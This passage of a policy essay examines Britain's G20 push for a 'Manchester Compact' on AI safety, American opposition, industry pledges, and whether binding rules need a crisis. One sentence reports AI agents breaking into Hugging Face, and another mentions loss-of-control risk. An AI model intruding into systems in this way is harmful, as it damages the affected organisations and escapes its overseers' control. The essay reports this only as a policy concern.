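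The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but by September the White House was asking developers to withhold new models from AISI, the most capable tester among America's allies. A partner in an American-led coalition can apparently lose its access without doing anything wrong. Joining may still be worthwhile, since countries that stay out could get access later or not at all. Brookings notes that middle powers fall back on arrangements led by Washington, such as Pax Silica, when they have not built their own.

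On the day of the lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made a rival offer, calling for a global AI cooperation organisation open to every country (Quartz, 2026). A coalition that restricted China's access to chips would have trouble getting China to accept its safety rules.

### Burnham's plan for the G20

Britain wants an agreement that includes both superpowers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he gave the proposed agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and four principles:

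- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The principles on openness and independent checks are the most useful, because a company could comply with them now. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first of the four principles for much more capable systems, as AISI warned in its letter to Burnham. None of the four has a threshold or a penalty. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and those may supply some of what is missing. According to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos (2026), Britain's first task will be to secure agreement on technical standards.

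The timetable is slow. Burnham will host the leaders' summit in November 2027, and The Straits Times reports that he accepted that the world could not wait until then to act. If AI cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, they would grow about fivefold between Burnham's announcement and the summit.

The G20's newly adopted position on AI regulation is another obstacle for the Compact. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press members not to create AI oversight bodies. The next day every member endorsed the Carolina Principles, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). These non-binding American guidelines favour separate rules for each sector over new AI regulators. Britain, which endorsed them, could avoid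 an open contradiction by arguing that existing bodies such as AISI can carry out independent checks. A new international inspectorate would be much harder to reconcile with the guidelines.

India is likely to support the Compact. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI with human oversight, safety by design and transparency (Outlook India, *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*). Ten months later the G20 endorsed Washington's light-touch guidelines instead, so Burnham will need more than agreement with his principles.

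His government has also made its case harder to argue by putting off a dedicated AI law, despite what Business Quarter notes is pressure from Parliament. Other governments may ask why they should accept independent checks that Britain has not made compulsory. Enikos also mentions disagreements within the British cabinet and warnings from technology companies.

Companies may prefer promises that they help to write. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on "responsible development" in early December. Talks on the principles followed a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a private non-profit, drafted the text. The signatures show that Britain can still bring the leading companies together. But the foundation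 cannot inspect models or fine companies, and most of the signatories had already made voluntary promises at the Seoul summit.

### Whether agreement needs a crisis or the superpowers

Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to win support for tighter financial regulation. A banking collapse helped Brown win that support, and Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding AI rules will probably need a similar shock.

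They start from the superpowers' interests as of March 2026. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little from an international agreement that constrains them. China cannot accept inspectors who would need access to the confidential workings of its models. Middle powers care more about access than regulation, and international bodies cannot enforce anything. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse than cooperation and by briefly giving a few leaders or experts the authority to override objections. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed binding conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks.

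Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they accept that many crises produce poor rules or none, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. They want governments to prepare now because the chance to act is usually brief. They recommend drafting treaty texts that already include red lines, giving safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, developing ways to shut models down, and opening private channels between rival governments.

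Their examples show that a crisis can lead to an agreement, but governments have also reached agreements without one. They concluded the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without a biological attack to prompt them, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer before most of the expected harm had occurred. Events in 2026 also suggest that a crisis would have to be severe to produce a treaty. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face and a cyberattack disrupted a British ministry, governments responded only with money and speeches. For loss of control, waiting for something worse could mean acting too late. The preparations are worth making even if the theory behind them is wrong.

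The Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol also had American support, and the Soviet Union helped to negotiate both. They support a different objection to Burnham's plan, which Krasodomski (2026) raises in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. This is clearly true of any limit on training, because a pause would not restrain any frontier developers if it bound only countries that have none.

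Other agreements need only the companies' cooperation. Without seeking US approval, the EU required American developers to report serious incidents. Several middle powers could adopt the same requirement and pool the reports. No jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' study has an office to combine them, but one would cost little compared with a supercomputer. Free riding would also be less of a problem than with a shared safeguard, because a country that left would stop receiving the reports.
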